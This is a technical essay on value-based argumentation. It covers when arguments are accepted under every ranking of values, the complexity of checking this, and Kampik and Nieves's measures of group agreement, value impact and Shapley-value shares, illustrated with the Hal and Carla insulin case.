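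The same reasoning can work with more than two values. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give an example about a city development project, with two arguments each about traffic (T1, T2), economics (E1, E2) and sustainability (S1, S2). Each argument attacks the next in the sequence T1, E1, E2, S1, S2, T2. (S2 also attacks E2, which does not affect the outcome for T2.) To reject T2, an audience would have to accept S2 and rank sustainability above traffic. It can accept S2 only if E2 defeats S1, which requires ranking economics above sustainability. It can accept E2 only if T1 defeats E1, which requires ranking traffic above economics. None of the six possible rankings meets all three conditions, so every audience accepts T2.

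The theorem does not cover the version with E and F, where B and F both attack A. When an argument has several attackers, an argument that defeats an attacker on one line may also defeat a defender on another. With only two values, it is easier to run the procedure for graphs without cycles once for each ranking.

### Odd rings with two values

In Dung's framework, none of the arguments in an odd-length cycle of attacks can be accepted. Bench-Capon and Dunne proved that if the arguments in such a cycle have exactly two values, at least one of the arguments is objectively acceptable.

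The ring divides into chains, called red or blue after their values. The colours alternate, so the number of chains is even. If every chain had odd length, the total length would be even. A ring of odd length therefore contains at least one chain of even length.

If this even chain is red, the audience accepts the first argument of the blue chain that follows it under either ranking. If blue ranks higher, the red attack on that argument fails. If red ranks higher, the previous blue chain's attack on the red chain fails, so the audience accepts the first red argument and rejects the last. Since the last red argument is the blue argument's only attacker, the audience accepts the blue argument.

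Dunne and Bench-Capon model Hal's case with such a ring in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*. Hal's permission to take the insulin (life) attacks his duty to replace it (property), because he may save himself even if he could never replace the insulin. That duty attacks the claim that he must leave Carla's property alone (property), and that claim attacks the permission. The two property arguments form an even chain, so every audience accepts the permission.

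An earlier model, which Bench-Capon built in 2002, leads to a different conclusion. It is a ring of five arguments from the same case, four based on life and one on property. The danger to Carla attacks Hal's plea that he was saving his life. The plea attacks the principle that people may not save themselves by endangering others. The principle attacks the excuse that Hal is poor, the excuse attacks the duty to compensate Carla, and the duty attacks the danger, because compensation would remove it. The four life-based arguments form an even chain, so the duty to compensate is objectively acceptable. In the full model, which has a sixth argument and some further attacks, Hal's plea is indefensible. If Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, the danger to her disappears from the graph and the two audiences agree on nothing.

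The same author, writing about the same case, found Hal's plea indefensible in one model and objectively acceptable in another. Both calculations are correct, but the models contain different arguments and attacks. Agreement across rankings is therefore only as secure as the parties' agreement on which arguments and attacks to include.

With three values, an even chain no longer guarantees that the next argument is objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon considers a ring of seven arguments in which two blue ones lead to three red ones and then to two green ones. The first and third red arguments are objectively acceptable. The first blue argument also follows an even chain, but it is not acceptable under one of the six rankings. Bench-Capon gives that ranking as green > red > blue, but this appears to be a mistake, because working through the attacks gives red > green > blue. People can therefore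 agree on this blue argument without agreeing on a complete ranking, provided that none of them holds that ranking.

### Why agreement depends on shared values

If every argument has its own value, no argument with an attacker can be objectively acceptable, because an audience can always rank the attacker's value first. Every attack on the attacker then fails, so the attacker is accepted and defeats its target. Kim and colleagues point out that every argument is still acceptable to an audience that ranks its value first.

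The same holds for any graph in which no attack connects two arguments with the same value, even if many arguments share a value. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson prove in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* that in such a graph the unattacked arguments are objectively acceptable and all the others are subjectively acceptable. Universal agreement on a contested argument therefore requires at least one attack between arguments with the same value. In Coleman's version, C's attack on B meets this requirement, since both arguments concern property. A factual reply such as G can have the same effect, since its attack also succeeds for everyone.

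This result fits the practical advice in *Agreeing to Differ* that persuaders should argue from their audience's values and not their own, even if this means using reasons they do not find persuasive. Bench-Capon does not consider this insincere, because the persuaders have other reasons for believing the conclusion.

The choice of labels also matters. If the person drawing Coleman's graph decided that C promotes fairness instead of property, an audience that ranks property first would keep B and reject A, so A would no longer be objectively acceptable. Finer distinctions between values can make a model more faithful to what people care about, but they can also remove agreements that a coarser model contains.

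### The cost of checking every ranking

The procedure is fast for one complete ranking. But n values have n! complete rankings, and an argument's status may depend on any of them. Two values require two runs, ten require up to 3,628,800, and fifteen require up to about 1.3 trillion. Bench-Capon suggests stopping as soon as two rankings give different results, since the argument must then be subjectively acceptable. Confirming that an argument is objectively acceptable or indefensible can still require checking every ranking.

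Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking of the values is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is accepted under every ranking is co-NP-complete. The second result means that deciding whether the argument is rejected under some ranking is NP-complete. A fast general method for any of these problems is therefore unlikely to exist. A given ranking is easy to check, but one under which the argument is accepted, or rejected, may be hard to find.

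The proof translates a standard hard problem into a dispute about values. The problem is to decide whether each variable in a set can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. Each variable becomes a ring of four arguments with two alternating values, so ranking one value above the other amounts to choosing true or false. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument, and arguments in the rings attack the clauses that a given choice satisfies. Some audience accepts the final argument exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

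Whether an argument is accepted can depend on how an audience ranks two particular values. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values *critical* for an argument if some audience that ranks the first above the second accepts the argument, but no audience with the reverse preference does. Deciding whether a pair is critical combines an NP question with a co-NP question and is DP-complete. They conclude that searching for such pairs in general is probably not worth the effort.

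Only some simplifications of the graph make the problem easy. It is trivial with one argument per value, but Kim and colleagues proved that it is hard when at most two arguments share any value, even if only one attack connects arguments with the same value. With the same limit of two arguments per value, the problem becomes manageable if the arguments can be divided into two groups with no attacks inside either group. Kim and colleagues also found an easy case using a second graph, which connects two arguments whenever one attacks the other or they share a value. If this second graph is close enough to a tree (technically, if it has bounded treewidth), the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

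In *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, Dunne draws an arrow from one value to another if some argument with the first value attacks an argument with the second. If these arrows form a tree, at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ partial rankings need checking for n values, or 16,384 for fifteen. If they form a single path, the number grows only with the square of n. Requiring the attacks between the arguments themselves to form a tree does not make the general problem easier, because shared values still connect distant branches.

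Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. Nofal and colleagues tested an algorithm that ranks values only as far as it needs to. On 428 randomly generated frameworks with nine values, it examined about six value orders on average, while the comparison method went through all 362,880. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because a simple search could also have stopped early whenever two rankings disagreed. Random graphs may also differ from real disputes, and their other tests suggested that the average amount of work still grows exponentially. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* examines another approach, which is to translate the question of subjective acceptance into a logical formula and give it to existing software for solving such formulas.

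These computing demands hardly matter when there are few values, as Bench-Capon expects. Dunne and Bench-Capon add that even when there are many values, a particular legal case or political decision involves only a few audiences. If four parties have known, complete rankings of fifteen values, and no cycle consists entirely of arguments with the same value, running the procedure once for each party shows which arguments all four accept, but not whether a fifth party with a different ranking would agree.

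## Measuring how far a group agrees

An argument is objectively acceptable only if it is accepted under every possible ranking of the values. Few contested arguments meet this standard, and a group that has to act can often manage with less agreement. Managers who disagree about which projects matter most may still agree enough to get on with the work, an attitude some of them call "disagree and commit". *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) presents a way to calculate how far the parties to a dispute agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

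In an earlier paper, *Approximating agreements in argumentation dialogues*, Nieves proposed measuring agreement by goals. The motivating example is a dispute between two transplant coordinators. One argues that an organ is not viable because the donor had a bacterial infection, which the recipient could catch. The other replies that the organ works well and that antibiotics would prevent the infection. Nieves writes the goals of such a dialogue as ordered options, such as a safe organ if possible and otherwise one with a disease that doctors can manage.

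The degree of agreement is a pair of numbers. The first is the fraction of all the goals that are still under consideration, and the second is the rank of the worst option achieved for any of them. The pair ⟨1, 1⟩ means that every goal gets its first option. If there are two goals, and one gets its first option and the other its second, the pair is ⟨1, 2⟩. Setting the second goal aside changes the pair to ⟨1/2, 1⟩, so the participants can see what they would gain by dropping a goal. The pair measures how well the arguments put forward so far serve a common list of goals, and does not compare one party's conclusions with another's.

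Kampik and Nieves (2021) sketched a measure of how far a group agrees in *Toward Consistent Agreement Approximation in Abstract Argumentation and Beyond*. They gave the results as ranks, with 1 as the best, so a higher number meant less agreement. Their poster for the same work already used fractions, with 1 for complete agreement, and the 2025 preprint gives the full definitions.

### From extensions to a degree of agreement

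The parties share a value-based argumentation framework and a semantics, and each has its own ranking of the values. They also settle on a *topic* T, the subset of arguments they want to agree on. Arguments outside the topic can affect which topic arguments a party accepts, but they do not count in the comparison.

Kampik and Nieves mainly use a similarity measure based on Hamming distance, which is the number of places where two strings of symbols differ. For two sets of arguments E and S,

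h(E, S, T) = (topic arguments in both sets + topic arguments in neither set) / |T|,

where |T| is the number of arguments in the topic. The result is the share of the topic on which E and S give the same verdict. A simpler measure ignores the arguments that both sets leave out:

i(E, S, T) = topic arguments in both sets / topic arguments in at least one set.

This intersection-based similarity is 1 if neither set contains any topic argument. The degrees below use Hamming similarity unless the text says otherwise.

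A party's *degree of satisfaction* with a set S is the similarity between S and the party's extension most similar to S. For a pair of parties, the degree of satisfaction is the highest similarity between any extension of one and any extension of the other.

With three or more parties, comparing them in pairs is not enough, because the extension that brings one party closest to a second may take it further from a third. Kampik and Nieves therefore look for a single compromise. Let S be any subset of the topic, and write φᵢ(S) for party i's satisfaction with it. The *degree of minimal agreement* is

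max over all S ⊆ T of ( min over all parties i of φᵢ(S) ).

This degree of agreement is the highest satisfaction that any compromise can give its least satisfied party. The degrees of *mean* and *median* agreement use the mean or median of the parties' satisfactions instead of the lowest. The best compromise can differ from one degree to another.

Kampik and Nieves illustrate this with four arguments, each of which has its own value. Arguments a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c. There are three parties, and each has only one preference:

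- Party 1 ranks a's value above b's, so b's attack on a fails. Its only preferred extension is {a, d}.
- Party 2 ranks b's value above a's, so a's attack on b fails. Since d defeats c, nothing else threatens b, and the extension is {b, d}.
- Party 3 ranks c's value above d's, so d's attack on c fails. Then c defeats b, and the extension is {a, c, d}.

The topic is all four arguments. Parties 1 and 2 give the same verdict on c and d, so their similarity is 1/2. It is 3/4 for parties 1 and 3, who differ only on c, and 1/4 for parties 2 and 3, who agree only on d. Here are four of the sixteen possible compromises:

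| Compromise | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, d} | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| {d} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| {a, c, d} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The degree of minimal agreement is 1/2, and the degrees of mean and median agreement are both 3/4. No other set improves on these figures. Parties 2 and 3 differ on three arguments, so any compromise must differ from at least one of them on two or more, and the lowest satisfaction can be at most 1/2. A median of 1 would require two parties to have the same extension.

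When every party has a single extension, a majority vote on each argument finds the compromise with the highest mean agreement. Two of the three parties accept a, one accepts b, one accepts c, and all accept d, so the best compromise is {a, d}. The majorities on a, b, c and d are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, and their average is the mean agreement of 3/4.

Minimal agreement has no such shortcut. With one extension per party, it amounts to the closest string problem, which is NP-hard. Kampik and Nieves leave the complexity of their measures for future work, but point out that the direct method must search every subset of the arguments. Twenty arguments have about a million subsets. They have published a Java program that does the search.

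### How the topic changes the answer

The case of Hal and Carla shows how much minimal agreement can change with the topic. In Christie's version, the party that puts life first accepts A, B and D, and the party that puts property first accepts A, C and D. A is the claim that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, and C is the claim that compensating Carla means he has not infringed her rights. Minimal agreement is 1 if the topic is A alone and 3/4 if it is all four arguments. It is 0 if the topic is C alone, because any verdict on C contradicts one of the parties.

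Suppose two parties have one extension each and differ on m of the arguments in the topic T. The best compromise matches each party on half of the disputed arguments, or as near to half as possible. Minimal agreement is therefore 1 − ⌈m/2⌉/|T|, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up, and mean agreement is 1 − m/(2|T|).

Applied to the successive versions of the story, the formula gives these degrees of minimal agreement:

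| Version | Topic: A | Topic: C | Topic: every argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Christie | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| With E and F | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| With G | 1 | 0 | 5/7 |

In the last row, the parties agree completely that Hal was justified but disagree completely about compensation, so 5/7 doesn't measure their agreement on either question. The figure also depends on how finely the debate is divided into arguments, because B, D and E each count as much as A.

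Adding uncontroversial arguments to the topic raises the degree of agreement without changing anyone's mind. If the topic consists of C and ten arguments on which the two parties give the same verdict, minimal agreement is 10/11 instead of 0. The result is the same whether they accept or reject all ten.

Adding an argument to the topic can raise minimal agreement even if the argument only restates the disagreement. In the tax dispute, one party accepts "raise taxes" and the other accepts "lower taxes". Minimal agreement is 0 if the topic is "raise taxes" alone, but 1/2 if the topic includes both arguments, because a compromise that rejects both matches each party on one of them.

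Kampik and Nieves acknowledge that their measures treat all topic arguments as equally important and all others as irrelevant, and suggest that weights could be added. Weights would help with the insulin case, where most people would care more about A and C than about the arguments that support or oppose them. But the group would have to agree on the weights, and people who rank life and property differently might weight the arguments differently too. It seems more practical to choose the topic before anyone calculates a degree of agreement, and to limit it to the decisions the group has to make.

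### Compromises that nobody could defend

The definition allows any subset of the topic as a compromise, even one that is not conflict-free or that no party can defend. In the four-argument example, {a, b, c, d} achieves the highest possible minimum satisfaction, although a and b attack each other and there are two more attacks among its members.

Christie's version has two compromises that give each party a satisfaction of 3/4. One consists of all four arguments, including the contradictory claims that Hal did and did not infringe Carla's rights. The other, {A, D}, looks more sensible. It combines A, the claim that Hal was justified, with D, the claim that nobody should die of poverty. But the property-first party accepts A only because C defeats B, the objection about property rights. This compromise omits C, so the party cannot defend A against B.

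This freedom is less strange given what Kampik and Nieves want to measure. They say they mainly want to assess how far diverging judgments align, in contrast to research on how a group should form a joint judgment. The compromise is therefore a reference point for measuring distances, and nobody has to adopt it. A group that intended to adopt it would need a stricter measure.

A stricter measure would count only positions that at least one party holds. Minimal agreement in Christie's version would then fall from 3/4 to 1/2, because the life-first position matches the property-first one on two of the four arguments. In the tax dispute, with both proposals in the topic, it would fall from 1/2 to 0. In the four-argument example it would stay at 1/2, because party 1's own extension is among the best compromises.

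A party with several extensions causes a different problem, because the measure always uses the extension closest to the compromise. In the road debate, an audience that ranks life first has two preferred extensions, one with speed cameras and one with driver education. If the topic is these two policies, the life-first party has a satisfaction of 1 both with a party that accepts only cameras and with a party that accepts only education. Yet those two parties have a satisfaction of 0 with each other.

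Two life-first parties also have a degree of agreement of 1, which is reasonable if they choose a policy together. But neither party's ranking favours cameras over education, so if they choose separately, one may install cameras while the other pays for education. For parties with more than one extension, the degree measures the agreement they could reach if each gave way where its values allow, so it may overstate how far their actual choices will match.

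### Minimal, mean and median agreement

Kampik and Nieves expect a single dissenter to affect minimal agreement the most and median agreement the least. For example, suppose ten people take part in the tax dispute, and both "raise taxes" and "lower taxes" are in the topic. Some of the participants accept only "raise taxes", and the rest accept only "lower taxes".

| Split | Minimal | Mean | Median |
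|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 1/2 | 6/10 | 1 |
| 5 to 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Median agreement stays at 1 until the group is evenly divided. With six people on one side and four on the other, a compromise that adopts the majority's position fully satisfies more than half of the group, so the other four do not affect the median. Minimal agreement drops to 1/2 with the first dissenter and stays there however many others join. Only the mean distinguishes all four cases, and here it equals the proportion of the group in the larger camp.

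Which measure of agreement a group should use depends on what the minority can do. If every party has to carry out the decision, or can block it, minimal agreement is the relevant measure. A median of 1 means that a government could win a vote, but it doesn't show how the losing side will behave afterwards, and "disagree and commit" relies on that side's cooperation.

Kampik and Nieves suggest using the degrees to decide whether to continue a discussion or move on, but they do not propose a threshold. A general one would be hard to justify, because the scale has no fixed value that means no agreement. For any compromise S, let the opposite set contain exactly the topic arguments that S leaves out. If a party has one extension, its similarities to the two sets add up to 1, and if it has several, its satisfactions add up to at least 1. So if the mean satisfaction with S is below 1/2, the mean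 satisfaction with the opposite set is above 1/2, and the same is true of the median. Mean and median agreement therefore never fall below 1/2, however much the parties disagree. It would be a mistake to read a mean of 0.6 as agreement on more than half of the topic arguments, since a 6 to 4 split over a single yes-or-no question gives the same figure.

### Credit for what everyone rejects

Hamming similarity counts a shared rejection as much as a shared acceptance, so measured agreement can be high even when people want entirely different things. Suppose a committee of k members has to choose one of k options. Each option promotes a different value and attacks all the others, and each member ranks a different value first. Every member then accepts exactly one option, and no two accept the same one.

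The best compromise under Hamming similarity is to accept nothing. This differs from each member's position on one option and matches it on the other k − 1, so minimal and mean agreement are both (k − 1)/k. That is 1/2 with two members and 9/10 with ten. The degree of agreement gets closer to 1 as the number of options the members disagree about increases.

Intersection similarity avoids this result because it doesn't count options that a member and the compromise both leave out. A compromise that omits a member's only option gives that member a satisfaction of 0, so the best compromise for the worst-off member includes all k options. Each member's satisfaction is then 1/k, so minimal agreement is also 1/k, or 1/10 for a committee of ten. That is a much better description of a committee in which nobody supports anyone else's proposal. But this compromise accepts all the options at once, even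 though they exclude one another.

The four-argument example has the same problem. Its minimal agreement is also 1/2 under intersection similarity, but only {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d} achieve it, and both contain a and b, which attack each other. Under Hamming similarity, the coherent position {a, d} achieves 1/2.

Neither measure is right for every topic. Agreement to reject an option should count when the rejection is a decision in its own right, as when doctors rule out a dangerous treatment. It should count for less when the options are mutually exclusive, because anyone who accepts one has to reject the others. The committee's 9/10 consists entirely of rejections of this second kind.

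In another example from Kampik and Nieves, the choice of measure matters more than they report. Three managers consider initiatives a, b and c. One favours all three, another favours only b and c, and the third favours none. They disagree because they apply different semantics to an argumentation framework, not because their values differ. Under Hamming similarity, minimal agreement is 1/3, and mean and median agreement are both 2/3. Kampik and Nieves give the same figures for intersection similarity, but by their own definition only the median is still 2/3. Mean agreement is 5/9, and minimal agreement is 0, because the third manager's position has zero similarity to any compromise that includes an initiative, and the other two positions have zero similarity to a compromise that includes none.

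### The treatment of failed attacks

Kampik and Nieves follow Bench-Capon in deleting an attack that fails for a party. They mention that other researchers treat such attacks differently and that their own measures could be adapted fairly easily. However, this adaptation can change the results a good deal.

Take again the two-argument case in which a attacks b, now with two parties that rank the values in opposite orders. The first party prefers a's value, so it accepts {a} under every treatment. The second prefers b's value, and what it accepts depends on the treatment:

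| Treatment of the failed attack | Second party's extensions | Minimal agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete it | {a, b} | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| reverse it | {b} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| keep it and ignore the preference | {a} | 1 | 1 |
| keep it and add its reverse | {a} and {b} | 1 | 1 |

Mean agreement ranges from 1/2 to 1, even though the arguments, the attack and the rankings are the same in every row. Deletion gives a higher mean than reversal because, under deletion, a party that overrides an objection still accepts it, and so shares that argument with the party that finds it decisive. Minimal agreement is the same for both, because either way the best compromise must differ from at least one party on one argument. In the last row, the second party could accept either argument, and the measure uses the extension that matches the first party's.

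If the objection is about cameras and privacy, the higher figure under deletion seems fair, because both parties recognise that cameras intrude on privacy and disagree only about whether to install them anyway. But if the topic is only the policy, as in a council vote, mean agreement is 1/2 under both treatments, since one party accepts the cameras and the other rejects them.

### A lower bound that fails for larger groups

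Mean and median agreement cannot fall below 1/2, and Kampik and Nieves also give a lower bound for minimal agreement. According to the preprint, it is always at least

⌊|T|/2⌋ / |T|,

where ⌊|T|/2⌋ is half the size of the topic, rounded down. This is 1/2 for a topic with an even number of arguments and slightly less for an odd number. The proof considers one party that accepts the whole topic and another that accepts none of it. A compromise that contains half of the arguments then matches each of them on about half of the topic. The proof takes this to be the worst possible case.

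Two parties can differ on at most |T| arguments, and substituting |T| for m in the formula above gives exactly the bound.

The bound also holds for three parties, but this needs a separate proof. The topic can be divided into pairs of arguments, with one left over if the number is odd. There are four possible verdicts on a pair: accept both, accept only the first, accept only the second, or reject both. Three parties with one extension each hold at most three of these verdicts, so at least one verdict is held by no party. On each pair, the compromise is the reverse, on both arguments, of a verdict that no party holds. Every party then agrees with the compromise on at least one argument in each pair, and therefore on at least half of the topic, rounded down. Additional extensions cannot lower a party's satisfaction, so the bound also holds for parties with more than one.

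Four parties can hold all four verdicts, and then the bound fails. The road debate provides an example if the government can afford to adopt both policies, so that Cameras and Education no longer attack each other. Privacy still attacks Cameras, and Cost still attacks Education. The topic is the two policies, and there are four parties with complete rankings:

| Ranking | Policies accepted |
|---|---|
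| freedom > budget > life | neither |
| budget > life > freedom | Cameras only |
| freedom > life > budget | Education only |
| life > freedom > budget | both |

A compromise can recommend neither policy, one of them, or both. In each case, one of the four parties holds the opposite view on both policies, so its satisfaction is 0. Minimal agreement is therefore 0, while the bound would require it to be at least 1/2. Mean and median agreement are both 1/2.

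The example is ordinary, with three values, no cycles, and four parties who have each made up their minds. The same thing happens with any number of independent policies if the group contains every combination of views, because every proposal then has someone who disagrees with all of it. For groups of four or more, the only lower limit on minimal agreement that holds for every topic is 0. Kampik and Nieves also use the bound to work out how far minimal agreement can fall when the parties add new arguments, so the error carries over to those results for groups of four or more.

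## Measuring one value's influence on agreement

When a group's degree of agreement is low, its members may want to know which value divides them. Kampik and Nieves mentioned in 2021 that their approach could trace the impact of values on agreement, but they gave no formula. Their 2025 preprint provides one, which they hope will help parties identify the values that are relevant sources of disagreement.

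Take a value v and delete every preference that involves v from every party's ranking. Keep the arguments, the attacks, the topic and all other preferences, and calculate the degree of agreement again. The *value impact* of v is

impact(v) = degree with all preferences − degree without the preferences involving v.

A value's impact is negative if the group would agree more without the preferences involving that value, and positive if it would agree less. Each value has a separate impact on minimal, mean and median agreement. If a party ranks a above b and b above c, deleting b still leaves a above c, because a transitive ranking already contains that preference.

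Kampik and Nieves apply the definition to their four-argument example. Parties 1 and 2 rank the values of a and b in opposite orders, and party 3 ranks c's value above d's. Deleting b's value leaves parties 1 and 2 with no preferences, so each has two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}. Party 3 still accepts {a, c, d}. The compromise {a, d} fully satisfies parties 1 and 2 and gives party 3 a satisfaction of 3/4.

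| Degree of agreement | With all preferences | Without b's value | Impact of b's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Mean | 3/4 | 11/12 | −1/6 |
| Median | 3/4 | 1 | −1/4 |

The same subtraction gives a value's impact for a pair of parties. Deleting b's value raises the satisfaction between parties 1 and 2 from 1/2 to 1, an impact of −1/2. The impact is also −1/2 for parties 2 and 3, and 0 for parties 1 and 3.

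Kampik and Nieves calculate the group impact of this value only. The tests that follow apply their definition to other values and disputes, and the results are not in their paper.

### Deleting a value makes the parties undecided

After the deletion, the arguments that promote the value remain in the graph, and every attack on or by them succeeds. The parties reason as if they had never compared that value with any other. Kampik and Nieves, however, describe the method as a comparison with a situation in which the value is absent.

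Settling a disagreement about a value can have a different effect from deleting it. Suppose all three parties came to rank a's value above b's. Parties 1 and 2 would accept {a, d}, party 3 would still accept {a, c, d}, and the degrees of agreement would be the same as after the deletion. If they all ranked b's value above a's instead, parties 1 and 2 would accept {b, d}, but party 3 would not change its position, because c still defeats b. Minimal agreement would stay at 1/2 and mean agreement at 3/4, and only the median would rise. The impact of −1/4 on minimal agreement therefore matches the gain from settling the dispute only if a's value is ranked higher. After the deletion, parties 1 and 2 have two extensions each, and the measure uses whichever is closer to party 3's.

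If nobody has preferences, all parties share one framework and have the same extensions. Any of these extensions, restricted to the topic, satisfies everyone completely, so the degree of agreement is 1. Taken together, preferences can therefore only lower agreement or leave it at 1.

This makes value impact uninformative in a dispute with only two values. Every preference then involves both values, so deleting either value deletes every preference and produces complete agreement. Each value's impact is therefore the original degree of agreement minus 1. In the tax dispute, with both proposals in the topic, equality and enterprise each have an impact of −1/2 on minimal agreement, which follows directly from minimal agreement being 1/2. The complete agreement is also of little practical use, since both parties could then accept either policy and would have no reason to choose between them.

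### A value that holds a group together

A single value can raise agreement, although preferences as a whole cannot. Suppose we take two arguments from the road debate, Cameras (life) and Privacy (freedom), and add a third, Reviews (budget). Reviews is the argument that privacy complaints should not be acted on because the legal reviews cost too much.

Reviews attacks Privacy, and Privacy attacks Cameras. Two parties rank life above freedom, but only the first ranks freedom above the budget. Both parties accept Cameras because Privacy's attack on it fails for each of them.

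With life deleted, Privacy now defeats Cameras for the first party, and Reviews still fails to defeat Privacy, so Cameras is rejected. For the second party, Reviews defeats Privacy, so Cameras survives. If the topic is Cameras alone, minimal agreement falls from 1 to 0, so life's impact on minimal agreement is +1. Its impact on mean agreement is +1/2, because an outcome can still satisfy one of the two opposed parties.

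Because the parties agreed about the value of life, their dispute over freedom and the budget did not affect the decision. Deleting either of those two values leaves both parties in favour of the cameras, so both values have an impact of 0, and the dispute cannot be seen from their impacts. It could still matter if the parties discussed a policy that did not save lives.

### Agreement on a different outcome

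Value impact measures only whether the parties' verdicts match, so it doesn't register when both parties reverse a verdict they share. In Christie's version of the case of Hal and Carla, both parties accept A, the claim that Hal was justified, but only the life-first party accepts B and only the property-first party accepts C. Without the preferences about life, D defeats C, which is B's only attacker, and B defeats A. Both parties then accept {B, D}, so they agree on every argument but no longer accept A.

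| Topic | Minimal agreement | Without life | Impact of life | Change in verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four arguments | 3/4 | 1 | −1/4 | A and C drop out, both accept B |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | both parties switch from accepting A to rejecting it |
| C only | 0 | 1 | −1 | the property-first party gives up C |

In the second row, life has no impact on agreement, even though deleting it reverses the unanimous verdict on whether Hal was justified. The deletion, rather than agreement, causes the reversal. If both parties put life first, or both put property first, they would agree completely and still accept A.

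In the version of the story where Carla has plenty of insulin, deleting the value of life raises minimal agreement over all seven arguments from 5/7 to 1, but both parties then accept only G, the statement about Carla's supplies. Once G has defeated F, the other five arguments form a ring of odd length in which every attack succeeds, so neither party can accept any of them. The parties agree completely because neither has a view about what Hal may do or what he owes.

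A group that wants to know how a value affects its decision therefore also needs to list the arguments that each party accepts before and after the deletion. The extensions needed for the value impact already contain this information, so the list takes almost no extra computation.

### Double counting and the Shapley value

The impacts of the values do not add up to the effect of all the preferences together. In the four-argument example, minimal agreement is 1/2 with the preferences and 1 without them, so their total effect is −1/2. Deleting any one of the four values raises minimal agreement to 3/4, so each value has an impact of −1/4, and the four impacts sum to −1. This is twice the total effect because every preference involves two values, and its effect is counted in full for both.

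The impacts of individual values can also add up to less than the total effect of the parties' preferences. Suppose a proposal faces two objections, each with its own reply. Each of the five arguments has its own value, and the topic is the proposal alone. One party ranks the value of each objection above the value of its reply, so both objections stand and it rejects the proposal. A second party has no preferences, so the replies defeat the objections and it accepts the proposal. Minimal agreement is 0, but it would be 1 without any preferences. Deleting any single value still leaves the first party with at least one undefeated objection, so every value has an impact of 0.

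Kampik and Nieves suggest the Shapley value as a possible improvement. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which players are added one at a time and a player's Shapley value is the average change in the total when that player is added, taken over all possible orders.

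Here the players are the values. Write g(S) for the degree of agreement when the parties keep only their preferences between values in the set S. If there are n values, the share of value v is

share(v) = Σ over S ⊆ V∖{v} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ g(S ∪ {v}) − g(S) ].

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the values in S come before v. The shares always sum to g(V) − g(∅), which is the actual degree of agreement minus 1. A value that never changes the degree of agreement gets a share of 0.

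In the four-argument example, b's value lowers minimal agreement only if a's value is already present, because the preferences of parties 1 and 2 involve both. a's value comes before b's in half of the 24 orders, and the drop is always 1/4, so b's value gets a share of −1/8. The other three values also get −1/8 each, and the shares sum to −1/2, as they should.

| | Impact: minimal | Share: minimal | Impact: mean | Share: mean | Impact: median | Share: median |
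|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's value | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/6 | −1/12 | −1/4 | −1/16 |
| b's value | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/6 | −1/12 | −1/4 | −1/16 |
| c's value | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/12 | −1/24 | −1/4 | −1/16 |
| d's value | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/12 | −1/24 | −1/4 | −1/16 |
| Sum | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1 | −1/4 |

The four values' impacts on the median add up to four times the actual drop in median agreement. The median stays at 1 with only the preferences about a and b, or only the preference about c and d, and falls to 3/4 with both. The drop requires all four values, so deleting any one of them reverses it completely. When the values are added one at a time, the last one added causes the whole drop, and each value is last in a quarter of the possible orders.

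Shapley shares also correct the zeros in the other two examples. In the dispute with two objections, the values of the objections and replies each get −1/4, and the value of the proposal gets 0. In the camera example, life gets +1/3, while freedom and the budget each get −1/6. These shares sum to 0 because the parties agree completely, but the negative shares show the dispute that the parties' shared view of life had hidden.

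They do not solve the problem with outcomes. In Christie's version, life and property each get −1/8 of the loss in minimal agreement over all four arguments, and again we can't infer anything about the verdict on A from this. The calculation also relies on many more hypothetical situations in which parties have forgotten some of their preferences.

The shares take a long time to compute when there are many values, because n values have 2ⁿ subsets and the degree of agreement must be calculated for each one. *Implementing Ranking-Based Semantics in ConArg* (2019), which ranks arguments using power indexes such as the Shapley value, notes that computing these indexes is NP-hard.

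### Contribution measures for arguments

Researchers have studied the choice between deletion and Shapley shares more thoroughly for the related question of how much one argument contributes to another's strength. Most of this work uses *gradual semantics*, which give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. In a *quantitative bipolar* graph, arguments can support as well as attack one another, and each has an initial strength that its supporters raise and its attackers lower.

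*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares four measures. In one example, arguments a, b and c each start with a strength of 0.5, b attacks a, and c supports b. The support raises b to 0.75, and b's attack then lowers a by 0.375, to 0.125.

| Measure | Contribution of b to a | Contribution of c to a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
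| Removal of the argument | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Removal, ignoring attacks on the argument and support for it | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
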